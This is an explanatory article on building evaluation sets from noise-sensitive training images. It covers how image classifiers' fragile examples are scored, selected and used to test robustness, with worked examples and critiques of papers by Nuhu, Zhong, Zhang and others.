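# Evaluation sets built from noise-sensitive training examples

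## What is a noise-sensitive training example, and why test on it?

A noise-sensitive training example is an image or other input that a classifier was trained on but still gets wrong in many slightly altered copies. The classifier usually gets the original right, but adding a little random noise, sometimes too little for a person to notice, changes its answer. A few researchers have proposed collecting the most noise-sensitive images in a training set, distorting them further, and using them to test how well the classifier performs under bad conditions.

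### Classifiers and their boundaries

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, the picture might be a photograph of a bald eagle from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier receives it as a grid of numbers, with three color values for each pixel, or about 150,000 numbers at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. A deep neural network puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces one raw score for each label. The last step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one, called the model's confidences. If "bald eagle" has a confidence of 0.97 and "kite" has 0.02, the predicted label is bald eagle. A network is not necessarily right 97 times in 100 when its confidence is 0.97.

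Training adjusts the network's weights until it assigns high confidence to the right labels on a large set of labeled pictures. A big enough network can get nearly all of its training pictures right, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Developers therefore keep a held-out set of labeled pictures that they use only for evaluation. The network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered held-out pictures it labels correctly, and its clean error is the share it gets wrong. CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes that appears throughout this research, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 held-out ones.

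Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each color value. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the surface where the predicted class changes is its decision boundary. The eagle photograph's margin is its distance from that boundary. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary a picture lies on, so an eagle photograph deep inside the eagle region counts the same as one right at the edge.

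Researchers probe the edge mainly with adversarial perturbations and common corruptions. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to make the model fail. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, works out whether raising or lowering each color value would increase the model's error, then shifts every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases it. In a common setting for CIFAR images, no color value may move by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Common corruptions, which are not computed to make the model fail, include blur, frost, fog, compression and sensor noise, each applied at several set levels of severity.

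Random noise moves the eagle photograph in an arbitrary direction. In a space of 150,000 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly parallel to the nearby boundary, so noise has to be much larger overall than an adversarial perturbation to move the photograph across it. A picture that crosses under mild noise probably has a small margin.

A network that is accurate on clean images can still misclassify many altered ones. *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models* (Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network whose error on CIFAR-10 rises from about 6% on clean images to about 65% when Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) is added to the pixels.

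### Testing on images the model already knows

Nuhu and colleagues, most of them at North Carolina A&T State University, show four training photographs of bald eagles that a trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, labels correctly. When they add Gaussian noise that they describe as imperceptible to the human eye, the same network mislabels one photograph as a pickelhaube (the spiked Prussian helmet) and the other three as different birds (American egret, oystercatcher and kite).

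Oddly, the network had trained on these same photographs with the correct labels. Ordinary training fits the network to each image and to any crops and flips the developers add, but it doesn't directly require the network to classify noisy copies correctly. A network can therefore fit a training image perfectly while the image remains close to the decision boundary.

Some training images lie closer to the network's decision boundary than others, so they can be ranked. The tester makes noisy copies of each image, called its neighbors, and scores the image by how often and how confidently the network mislabels them. Nuhu and colleagues then take the worst-scoring images from every class until they have as many as the usual test set. For CIFAR-10, that means 10,000 images, a fifth of the training data. They distort these images with six kinds of adversarial attack and fifteen common corruptions,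 and measure the network's error under each. They call the fragile images "weak robust samples"; a plainer name for the collection is "noise-selected set". The network whose errors determine the ranking is called the selecting model, and a different network might yield different images.

One argument for testing on noise-sensitive examples, even though distorted test sets already exist, comes from Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*. They compare an overall robustness figure to an estimate of how buggy a program is, made without locating the bugs. In their example, a well-trained network classified rotated copies of one bird picture as an airplane, a cat and a dog, but still classified a second bird picture as a bird under the same rotations. An average over the whole test set hides that difference. A developer who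 wants to repair the network, or a user who wants to know when to distrust it, needs to know which pictures are sensitive.

Nuhu and colleagues adopt this argument, but their procedure produces an error rate for each type of distortion, such as frost or glass blur, averaged over thousands of selected images. These rates show which distortions the model handles worst, but existing corruption benchmarks also report results by distortion. The case for fragile images therefore depends on whether they reveal these weaknesses more clearly than ordinary images do. The group claims that they do, calling them an early and sensitive indicator of a model's weaknesses. This is plausible because images near the boundary should be the first to cross it when conditions get worse.

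Distorted copies also need no new annotation, because each one keeps the label of its original. A photo of an eagle is still labeled "eagle" after noise is added. This works only while the object remains recognizable. Zhong and colleagues note that researchers routinely make this assumption for rotated and shifted images. It is less reliable for the harshest corruptions.

Holding out a validation set also leaves the network fewer labeled images to learn from, which hurts most when data are scarce. If the test images come from the training set, the developer can train on everything, and Nuhu and colleagues recommend their procedure for this situation. However, their experiments do not test it in that situation. The datasets they use, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class portion of ImageNet, all come with thousands of held-out images. Their measure of how badly a distortion hurts also divides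 the error under that distortion by the clean error on the held-out set, so a developer with no held-out images would need another denominator.

Testing on training data also breaks a basic rule of machine learning, which exists because a network can score well on examples it has only memorized. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) randomly shuffles the labels of a group of training images that the paper classes as unlearnable for the network. It then puts a ResNet-18 through adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed copies of the training images computed to fool it. The network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled images, meaning that it reliably gave the meaningless labels even under attack. Its robust accuracy on held-out images deteriorated in the same pattern as when the labels were correct.

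A network's predictions can thus be completely stable around a training image without the network having learned anything that applies to new images. Failure on a noise-selected set is therefore more informative than success, because the network has already trained on those images. Success is especially weak evidence if the network also trained on distorted copies of them. Nuhu and colleagues use distorted held-out images instead when they compare retrained networks. The error rate on a noise-selected set also cannot be used to estimate the error rate in everyday use, because the set is chosen to contain the worst images in the training set.

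### Noise in the image and noise in the label

Noise sensitivity here concerns changes to an image's pixels while its label stays the same. It is easy to confuse with label noise, which means wrong labels, such as an eagle photograph filed under "kite".

Input noise and label noise call for different handling in a test. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025), a proposal for choosing among clinical prediction models of similar accuracy, repeatedly adds random noise to the input features of the validation data and prefers the model whose predictions stay most consistent. It leaves the validation labels alone, on the ground that label noise at that stage can distort the comparison. When a label is wrong, a correct prediction is counted as an error. Injecting wrong labels during training, however, is an established way to study robustness, and the shuffled-label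 experiment does this. A training image with a wrong label may well be sensitive to pixel noise too.

### Where the idea comes from

In an early paper in this line of work, *A Noise-Sensitivity-Analysis-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) wanted to produce adversarial examples with less wasted effort. Some images resist noise so well that an attacker has to add a lot of it, and the result may be meaningless or easy for a defense to detect. They reasoned that it would be better to start from images whose classification changes with little noise.

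Their motivating observation involved two handwritten digits. They made 50 copies of each and inverted a random two-by-two-pixel patch in every copy. The network mislabeled 8 copies of the first digit and 5 of the second. On the clean images, the network's top confidence for the first digit was 0.81, with the runner-up at 0.18; for the second, the top confidence was 0.95 and the runner-up 0.03. They repeated the exercise ten times, and the first digit never produced fewer failures than the second. Two digits and a gap of three failures are thin evidence, and they went on to a larger experiment. But if images with a narrow lead between the top two confidences are more sensitive to noise, a tester can use the clean confidences to rank images by sensitivity, without making any noisy copies.

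Zhang and colleagues defined an image's noise sensitivity as the share of its altered copies that make the network fail, which is close to how the later work uses the idea. However, they ranked test images rather than training examples, and they used the highest-ranked ones as starting points for attacks. Neither of the two most relevant later papers cites them, so the groups may have reached similar ideas independently.

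Zhong and colleagues at Columbia University came from software testing and published their study at a software engineering conference in 2021. They studied changes that occur without an attacker. They made altered copies of each image by rotating it up to 30 degrees and shifting it up to 3 pixels, and, for self-driving models, by adding rain and fog. They then computed each image's neighbor accuracy, the share of its copies, including the original, that the network labels correctly. They called images whose neighbor accuracy fell below a chosen threshold "weak points".

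They used this knowledge to build two detectors, each of which can flag an incoming picture as a weak point so that a user treats the prediction with more caution. One detector uses the network's internal features, and the other only needs to query the network with a few altered copies of the picture. They did not assemble the weak points into an evaluation set, but they suggested generating harder test cases from them in future work.

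The North Carolina group built on this work. Largely the same people had already used the robustness of single inputs in adversarial training in a conference paper, *Local (Per-Input) Robustness Based Guided Adversarial training of Deep Neural Networks* (Nuhu, Nabil and colleagues, 2023). The 2025 paper credits Zhong, Tian and Ray with first using weak samples to evaluate models and presents its own contribution as the next step, from flagging fragile images to finding out which distortions a model cannot handle. It also replaces rotations with random noise, takes its images from the training set, and uses the results in retraining.

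*A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models* (2025) is a preprint with a single version, dated 23 September 2025, and its preprint record lists no journal reference. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, which matters because most of the direct evidence on noise-selected sets comes from this one group. The group has made its procedure for preparing the sets public, so a replication could build on it.

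*TestifAI* (August 2026) addresses a related problem. It tests a model under a range of perturbation settings and trains a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, on the outcomes. The forest then predicts how robust the model will be under a given setting, so users can judge where the model is weak without running every test. The method scores perturbation settings and does not identify fragile training images.

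## How are the examples scored and selected?

To build a noise-selected set, a tester scores every training image and then decides which images are bad enough to include. *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models* does this with a short algorithm called the per-input resilient analyzer. The tester supplies a trained network, the labeled images it was trained on, a noise size and the number of noisy copies to make of each image.

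### The ranking procedure

Take one CIFAR-10 training photograph of a cat. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a random number for every color value in the photograph, multiply each by the noise size, 0.22, and add the results to the photograph. This gives one neighbor.
2. Run the neighbor through the network. If the answer is "cat", the neighbor scores 0. If the answer is wrong, the neighbor scores the network's confidence in it, so "dog" at a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9.
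3. Repeat until there are 50 neighbors, and average their scores. The average is the photograph's misprediction score.
4. Score all the other cats in the same way and sort them from highest to lowest.
5. Do the same for each of the other classes, and take an equal number of images from the top of every list.

In symbols, for an image *x* with label *y* and neighbors *x*₁ to *x*₅₀:

*M*(*x*ᵢ) = 0 if the network labels *x*ᵢ as *y*; otherwise, the highest softmax confidence among the labels other than *y*

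score(*x*) = [*M*(*x*₁) + *M*(*x*₂) + … + *M*(*x*₅₀)] / 50

The score is the share of neighbors that the network mislabels, multiplied by its average confidence in those wrong labels. It ranges from 0, when the network labels every neighbor correctly, to nearly 1, when it mislabels every neighbor with nearly full confidence.

To score an image, the algorithm adds up the highest confidences given to its misclassified neighbors and divides by all 50 neighbors. This makes more sense than dividing by the number of misclassified neighbors, and a replication should do the same. An earlier passage in the paper describes the score as the average of the highest confidences given to an image's neighbors "when they are misclassified", which could mean an average over only those neighbors. An image with one misclassified neighbor in 50, at a confidence of 0.9, would then score 0.9 instead of 0.018 and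 rank near the top.

To match the size of the usual test set, Nuhu and colleagues take the 1,000 most sensitive of the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class and the 100 most sensitive of 500 in each CIFAR-100 class. For their 100-class portion of ImageNet, they take 50 images per class from about 1,200. The CIFAR sets hold the most sensitive 20% of each class, and the ImageNet set holds about 4%. Other things being equal, the ImageNet selection is more extreme, so its error rates aren't directly comparable with those of the CIFAR sets.

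Taking equal numbers from each class keeps the set balanced, like the test set it stands in for. However, the 1,001st most sensitive cat image is left out even if it is far more sensitive than the 1,000th truck image. If a class has fewer than 1,000 fragile images, less sensitive ones fill the rest of its quota.

Zhong and colleagues instead used a neighbor accuracy threshold of either 0.75 or a stricter 0.50. For their CIFAR-10 networks, 40% of the training images fell below 0.75 and 16% fell below 0.50 when the neighbors were rotated and shifted copies. A more robust network has fewer weak images, so a threshold gives it a smaller set, while a quota gives every network a set of 10,000 images regardless of its robustness.

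The algorithm also doesn't check whether the network classifies the original photograph correctly. An image that the network gets wrong without noise will usually stay wrong with noise, so it will score highly. This probably affects few images when accuracy on the training set is close to 100%, though mislabeled photographs may be among them. A tester who wants only images that the network gets wrong because of noise could remove the others by running the network once on the original photographs.

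### Often wrong or confidently wrong

Suppose the network mislabels 10 of the cat's 50 neighbors, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 18 of a truck's 50 neighbors, each with a confidence of 0.5. The cat's misprediction score is 10 × 0.9 / 50 = 0.18 and the truck's is 18 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.18, so the two are equally sensitive by this measure.

Their neighbor accuracies are 0.80 and 0.64. At the 0.75 threshold that Zhong and colleagues used, the truck is a weak point and the cat isn't. (Including the original image, as they do, changes the figures only slightly, to 41/51 and 33/51 if the network gets both originals right.)

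A good reason to weight by confidence is that a system that passes uncertain predictions to a person would probably catch the truck errors at 0.5 but let the cat errors at 0.9 through. But softmax confidences also depend on how a network scales its raw scores. Dividing all the raw scores by two lowers the confidences without changing any predicted label or neighbor accuracy.

The confidences don't all shrink equally. If the remaining 0.1 of confidence in the cat errors is on a single label, 0.9 becomes 0.75. If the remaining 0.5 in the truck errors is spread evenly over five labels, 0.5 becomes about 0.31. The cat now scores 0.15 and the truck 0.11, so the cat ranks above the truck instead of tying with it, although no prediction has changed.

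This makes misprediction scores hard to compare between networks, and a ranking may partly reflect how confident a network tends to be. Nuhu and colleagues do not report comparing their score with plain neighbor accuracy, so there is no evidence yet that the weighting selects better test images.

Both scores require the correct label, which the incoming pictures that Zhong and colleagues wanted to flag don't have. They therefore looked at how widely the network's answers scatter across an image's neighbors, using the Simpson diversity index:

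λ = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²

Here *k* is the number of classes and *p*₁ is the share of neighbors that the network puts in class 1, and so on. In their example, an image and its four neighbors make five pictures. If the network labels two of them A and three B, λ = 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it labels two A, two B and one C, λ = 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. The name is confusing because a *lower* index means more diverse answers. When all the answers agree, λ is 1.

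If all of the cat's mislabeled neighbors have the same wrong label, its index is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The truck's index is 0.64² + 0.36² = 0.54.

| | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors mislabeled | 10 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Confidence in the wrong answers | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Misprediction score (higher is more sensitive) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Neighbor accuracy (lower is more sensitive) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Simpson index (lower is more sensitive) | 0.68 | 0.54 |

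The index and neighbor accuracy rank real images similarly. The Spearman correlation between them, which measures how well two rankings agree, ranged from 0.853 to 0.984 across nine pairings of three networks with three datasets. These figures exclude images with perfect neighbor accuracy, and including them raised the correlations. Zhong and colleagues found that as an image gets weaker, the network tends to spread its neighbors across more classes instead of assigning them all to one wrong class.

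The formula does not account for consistent errors. If a network calls a cat "dog" in all 50 copies, λ is 1 and the image looks perfectly robust, even though its neighbor accuracy is 0 and its misprediction score is high. This is tolerable in a warning system that has no labels, but training images are labeled, so a tester building a noise-selected set has little reason to accept it.

### Scores from one clean pass

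All of these scores need dozens of predictions per image. Zhang and colleagues instead rank images by the network's confidences on the clean image. They sort the confidences from largest to smallest, *p*₁ to *pₙ*, and compute one of three quantities:

- Probability difference: (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/1 + (*p*₂ − *p*₃)/2 + … + (*pₙ*₋₁ − *pₙ*)/(*n* − 1). The gap between the top two labels counts most.
- Probability variance: the sum of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² over all the labels, where *p̄* is the average confidence.
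- Probability entropy: −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *pₙ* log *pₙ*). It is 0 when the network puts everything on one label and grows as the confidences even out.

In the motivating example, the more sensitive of two handwritten digits has confidences of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, with the rest at zero. Its probability difference is 0.63 + 0.17/2 + 0.01/3, or about 0.72. The less sensitive digit has confidences of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and its probability difference is about 0.93. The variances are 0.59 and 0.80, respectively, and the entropies, using natural logarithms, are 0.53 and 0.25. All three measures put the digits in the same order of sensitivity.

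Because the confidences add up to one, the variance equals the sum of their squares minus 1/*n*. This is the Simpson index formula minus a constant, applied to the network's confidences on one clean image instead of its answers on many noisy ones.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks on each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They made 100 copies of each test image, changed a two-by-two-pixel patch in each, and recorded the share that fooled the network. An exponential curve fitted this share well for every network, dataset and quantity, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

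They then compared the 1,000 images ranked most sensitive with 1,000 random ones, counting how many altered copies they had to try before one fooled the network. With one network on CIFAR-10, the images ranked highest by probability difference took about 2 tries, and the random ones took about 609. The smallest improvement was with the other network on CIFAR-100, where the top-ranked images took 8 tries and the random ones took 41.

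These effects are large and their direction is believable, but the paper is careless, so the exact figures deserve caution. Its results table gives reductions of 80% to 99.7%, while the text gives 30% to 60%. The text also works through an example (2.5 tries against 5) that isn't in the table, and it uses the name of another method, ART4SQLi, in that example. The paper describes the patch changes as optimized by a search algorithm in one place and as random in another. The fitted curves for entropy slope downward, which would mean sensitivity falls as entropy rises, but under the paper's definition the two should rise together.

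Zhang and colleagues conclude that probability difference is the best of the three because its fitted curve was steepest in six of eight cases. But the slopes aren't comparable, because entropy can reach 2.3 with ten classes while probability difference can't exceed 1. Judged by the number of tries, probability difference came first on all four datasets with one network. With the other network, it came last on three datasets and did not come first on the fourth.

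One-pass scores did less well in a test by Zhong and colleagues, whose baseline check flagged a test image as weak if the network's top confidence on the unaltered image fell below a cutoff. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, with the neighbor accuracy threshold at 0.75, the check flagged 1,424 images, 1,218 of them correctly, but caught only about a quarter of the weak images. The group's own detector, which used the Simpson index and 15 rotated and shifted copies of each image, caught about 93% with only 257 false alarms.

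A looser cutoff would have caught more weak images but also produced more false alarms. Zhong and colleagues report that many images have poor local robustness even though the network classifies them correctly and with high confidence. A ranking by clean confidence would put these images near the bottom, and they are the ones a developer is least likely to find by other means.

One-pass scores would probably do worse on training images than on the test images in these experiments. Training pushes confidence on the training images toward 1, which leaves less variation for a one-pass score to use.

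One-pass scores also save little time on small images. Zhong and colleagues measured about 0.03 milliseconds to transform and classify each CIFAR-10 copy in batches of 100. At that speed, scoring all 50,000 training images with 50 copies each, or 2.5 million predictions, would take under a minute and a half. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixels and usually goes through a larger network, so one-pass scores could be more useful there, perhaps as a first filter before the noisy copies.

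### How much noise to add

The noise must be large enough to rank the images, since nearly all of them score 0 with very little noise, but not so large that the network fails on every image. Nuhu and colleagues measured accuracy over a range of noise sizes and looked for the size at which the network got about half its answers right. This was between 0.20 and 0.22 depending on the dataset, and they used 0.22 throughout. They describe the choice as a balance between testing robustness and keeping the noise imperceptible.

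It is hard to tell what 0.22 means, because the paper is unclear about the type of noise and doesn't give the scale of the color values. It calls the noise in the bald eagle example Gaussian, which has no upper limit, but it also describes every neighbor as "bounded" by the noise size. That suits uniform noise, where all values in a fixed range are equally likely. The algorithm just has the word "random". Anyone repeating the work would have to look for the noise type and the color scale in the group's public code, because the possible meanings of 0.22 differ a lot.

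If color values run from 0 to 1, as is common, 0.22 corresponds to 56 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. That is seven times the 8-step limit common for adversarial perturbations on CIFAR images, and noise that large would be easy to see in most photographs. Many developers instead normalize the values before giving them to the network, by subtracting each color channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. On that scale, 0.22 is about 11 steps.

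Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, added uniform noise to CIFAR-10 images and tested a wide residual network that had been trained without noise. With noise of up to 8 steps in either direction, the network classified 89.4% of the test images correctly. With noise of up to about 25 steps, it classified 57.6% of the test images and 60.0% of the training images correctly.

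Noise of 11 steps therefore looks too mild to bring a similar network down to 50%, and the 0-to-1 scale fits better. Even on that scale, "random" could mean three different things:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 56 steps.
- Uniform noise between −56 and +56 steps, which has a standard deviation of about 32.
- Uniform noise between 0 and 56 steps, which is what many programming libraries return by default. It has a standard deviation of about 16 and also brightens the whole picture by 28 steps on average.

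The noise that brought Wang's network to 57.6% has a standard deviation of about 15 steps, closest to that of the uniform noise between 0 and 56. But this comparison is inconclusive because Nuhu and colleagues used other networks, and a brightness shift has its own effects.

The right noise size also depends on how the network was trained. When Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on images with the 25-step noise already added, it classified 95.6% of the noisy training images correctly. With the same noise, most of that network's training images would score at or near zero. A tester who ranks images for several networks must either retune the noise for each one, which makes the scores hard to compare, or keep it fixed, which may make the rankings for the more robust networks mostly random.

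Noise set to bring accuracy down to 50% may also be too strong for finding the most sensitive fifth of the images. If the accuracy was measured on the training images, the network misclassified half of each image's neighbors on average. In an extreme case, it could misclassify every neighbor of half the images and none of the others. Then 25,000 CIFAR images would tie with a neighbor accuracy of 0, and only the confidence weighting would decide which 10,000 were selected. Those would be the images on which the network is most confidently wrong under heavy noise, which may not be the ones that fail first as the noise increases.

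Real scores are presumably less lopsided than that, but Nuhu and colleagues do not report their distribution. Using milder noise, so that the network fails mainly on the most fragile images, would separate those images from the rest more directly. A tester could also score each image at several noise sizes and see at which size the network starts to fail.

### How many noisy copies to make

Nuhu and colleagues used 50 neighbors per image because, they say, earlier work had shown that the average misprediction score is stable at that number. However, the study they cite, by Zhong, Tian and Ray, does not use a misprediction score.

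Zhong and colleagues varied the number of neighbors used to label images as strong or weak when training one of their two detectors. They measured the detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged images that are truly weak with the share of weak images that the detector flags. On CIFAR-10, F1 was 0.49 with 6 neighbors, 0.572 with 25, 0.581 with 50, and 0.582 with 200. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it peaked at 0.624 with 25 neighbors and fell to 0.603 with 200. They chose 50 because F1 changed little beyond 25.

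The detector's F1 can be stable even when the scores of individual images are not, because the detector learns from tens of thousands of images and errors in individual labels largely average out. On Fashion-MNIST, F1 was already 0.77 with 6 copies of each image and reached only 0.794 with 200. But six copies are far too few for ranking thousands of images, because they can only give an error rate of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on.

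If the network mislabels a share *p* of all possible neighbors of an image and the tester draws *n* of them, the standard error of the observed error rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 50, this is about 0.057, so the observed error rate will fall between roughly 0.09 and 0.31 in about 95% of repetitions. Halving the standard error takes four times as many neighbors.

Misprediction scores have sampling error too, and it grows with the model's confidence in its wrong answers. Suppose the model misclassifies the cat at a true rate of 0.2 with confidence 0.9, and the truck at a true rate of 0.36 with confidence 0.5. Both have a true score of 0.18, but the standard error is 0.051 for the cat and 0.034 for the truck. If the cutoff for entering the set is 0.25, the cat is more likely to be included by chance.

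The number of noisy copies needed per image depends on what is being measured. Wang and colleagues wanted the average error under noise over a whole dataset, and they found that one noisy copy per image was often accurate enough, because the sampling errors cancel when averaged over many images. With 50,000 images and an error rate of 50%, the standard error of the average is only about 0.2 percentage points. They add that a dataset of only about 100 images requires a precise estimate of each image's error rate. Ranking requires the same precision for a dataset of any size, because each image is ranked by its own score.

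### Why the top scores are too high

An image can get a high score because it is sensitive or because its 50 draws happened to put the score above its true sensitivity. Choosing the highest scores favors both, so the average score of the selected images overstates their true sensitivity, even though each score is an unbiased estimate on its own.

If every image in a class had a true error rate of exactly 0.2, the observed rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.057. The fifth of the images with the highest observed rates would average about 0.28. If the tester drew 50 new neighbors for each of those images, their average would drop back to about 0.2.

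Real images differ in their true error rates, which makes the overstatement smaller. Suppose the true error rates in a class follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 50 draws, the top fifth would show an average error rate of about 0.79, only slightly above their true average of about 0.77. However, about a quarter of the selected images would change if the tester reran the ranking with new noise, and about an eighth would still change with 200 draws. Most of the images that swap places are close to the cutoff, so the set stays about equally difficult. These changes matter more to a developer who wants to inspect or repair particular images.

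This bias mostly doesn't affect the error rates that Nuhu and colleagues report. They applied new distortions after choosing the images, so a lucky draw during selection doesn't change those rates. The bias would matter if someone used the selected images' misprediction scores to measure how fragile those images are. The group does not report how much its sets change when it draws the noise again.

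The simplest remedy is to use one batch of draws to choose the images and a fresh batch to score them. For CIFAR, testing another 50 neighbors for each of the 10,000 selected images adds 500,000 predictions to the original 2.5 million. The new scores have no selection bias from the first batch, but sensitive images missed in that batch are still left out.

Wang and colleagues also tried adaptive stratified sampling, which gives more draws to the images whose results have varied most so far. A few draws are enough to show that the network gets nearly all of an image's neighbors right, or nearly all of them wrong. For the same number of predictions, the method gave a somewhat steadier estimate of average error on small datasets and no noticeable benefit on large ones.

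That work estimated an average, but adaptive sampling could help a ranking more, because only the images near the cutoff are in doubt. In the bell-curve example, the cutoff is an error rate of about 0.68. An image with that true rate would have no errors in ten draws about once in 90,000 tries. A tester could make ten copies of each image, discard the images with no errors, and use the saved predictions on images closer to the cutoff. Unbiased scores would still require a final batch of fresh draws, since the adaptive steps also favor images whose early draws happened to produce more errors than their true rates would predict.

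## What failures do they reveal that clean accuracy hides?

Clean accuracy can hide individual images that a network labels correctly only when they are unaltered. It can also hide conditions, such as frost or sensor noise, under which the network fails on many images at once. The best evidence on individual images comes from Zhong and colleagues, who rotated and shifted their images rather than adding noise. Nuhu and colleagues used noise to choose their images, but they report failures by condition.

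### Fragile pictures

Zhong and colleagues trained three kinds of network (a residual network, a wide residual network and VGG, an older convolutional design) on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the networks labeled 89% to 91% of the clean test images correctly. Yet 42% of the test images had a neighbor accuracy below 0.75, meaning the network mislabeled more than a quarter of their rotated and shifted copies, and 20% were below 0.50. The shares for training images were only slightly lower, at 40% and 16%, so training on an image did little to help the network label its rotated and shifted copies correctly.

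The 42% is an average over the three networks. The counts of weak images found and missed in the group's detection results imply that about 51% of the test images were weak for the residual network, 40% for the wide one and 36% for VGG. These differences don't show up in clean accuracy. The residual network was 0.3 percentage points ahead of VGG on clean images (89.3% against 89.0%) but 7 points behind on the altered copies (68.5% against 75.5%).

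The network gets some weak images wrong anyway. The residual network mislabeled about 1,070 of the 10,000 clean test images. Even if all of those were weak, it still labeled nearly 4,000 weak images correctly, or about 45% of all the images it got right.

The same network design did even worse on Fashion-MNIST, despite a higher clean accuracy:

| Residual network trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered copies | Test images with neighbor accuracy below 0.75 (implied) |
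|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 68.5% | 51% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.3% | 78.9% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93.5% | 63.0% | 65% |

The way the group trained the networks may partly explain this. The group randomly shifted the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 2 pixels but left the other two datasets unchanged. None of the networks trained on rotated images, and 30 degrees is a big tilt for a shirt that is always upright in the training data. Neighbor accuracy therefore partly measures which changes the developers left out of training. That is worth knowing if the camera might be crooked, but this failure is easier to explain than a network changing its answer because of invisible noise.

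Much smaller movements also disrupt much larger networks. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight change in camera direction that moved the picture by one pixel. For about 40% of test images, this significantly changed the internal representation produced by leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. A changed representation doesn't always change the label, so this 40% isn't comparable with the shares above.

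### What confidence misses

The network is mostly confident even about its fragile images. On CIFAR-10, the confidence check that Zhong and colleagues used as a baseline caught only about a quarter of the residual network's fragile images (1,218, against 4,714 for their neighbor-based detector). The gap was wider on Fashion-MNIST, where the check found 428 of about 6,500 fragile images and the detector found 6,422.

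The check's warnings were seldom wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, only 11 of 439 were false alarms. Low confidence is therefore a good sign that an image is weak, but high confidence is poor evidence that it's robust.

The comparison favors the neighbor-based detector, though. It flagged more than three times as many CIFAR-10 images as the confidence check, and the paper doesn't give the confidence cutoff, so it's unclear how much a looser cutoff would have narrowed the gap. The detector also uses copies made with the same rotations and shifts that define a weak image, so it should do well.

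The group's other detector is a fairer comparison because it needs no altered copies of the incoming picture. It is a small network, trained on the training images, that identifies weak images from the output of the classifier's second-to-last layer. It found 3,844 of the weak CIFAR-10 images, about 76%, with 764 false alarms. A single clean pass therefore produces a lot of information about fragility, and users miss most of it if they look only at the top confidence.

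In the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, images with a neighbor accuracy below 0.50 were, on average, nearly as close to another class as to their own. For each image, the group divided the distance to the center of its own class by the distance to the nearest other class center, both measured in the second-to-last layer. This ratio averaged 0.96 for the weak images and 0.58 for the rest, which fits the idea that the weak images lie near the decision boundary.

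Scores from one clean pass are better at identifying easily flipped images in adversarially trained networks. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied a range of these networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated each test image's margin by searching for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer, and compared it with the logit margin, which is the gap between the network's top two raw scores on the clean image. In all but two CIFAR-10 networks, the two measures ranked the images similarly, with a correlation of up to 0.86, and the logit margin was very good at identifying images that an attacker could flip by changing each color value by at most 8 steps.

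This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result above, since Zhong and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way and tested rotations. But it means a developer shouldn't assume confidence is useless for every network. A quick check is to score a sample of images with noisy copies and see whether the clean scores rank the images the same way.

### Rain and fog on a simulated road

Zhong and colleagues also tested three networks that steer a car in a simulator. Each takes a picture from the car's central camera and returns a steering angle. They used image-editing software to add heavy rain to half of each picture's copies and fog to the other half.

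A predicted steering angle almost never matches the human driver's exactly, so a prediction counted as wrong only if its error exceeded a tolerance. The tolerance was based on the network's own mean squared error on the unaltered pictures, multiplied by three in the main results. By this standard, a network called Epoch had a neighbor accuracy below 0.75 on 45.8% of the scenes it handled correctly in clear conditions.

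The detection counts imply that about 59% of all evaluation scenes were weak for Epoch, including those it got wrong to begin with, compared with about 23% for NVIDIA's DAVE-2 and 17% for Chauffeur. These figures make Epoch look the most fragile, but they don't rank the three networks properly, because the tolerance depends on each network's own error. A network that steers more accurately in clear weather has to meet a stricter standard in the rain.

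The pictures are also separate frames with artificial weather. A wrong steering angle in one frame may not matter if the next angle corrects it, and the experiment doesn't show how often the car would have left the road.

### From rotations to noise

Rotation, shifting, rain and fog are all transformations. None of these results shows how many pictures are fragile under random noise.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define an image's average-case robustness as the probability that the network's answer stays the same when Gaussian noise is added. This is close to neighbor accuracy, except that it compares the network's answers on noisy images with its answer on the clean image instead of with the correct label.

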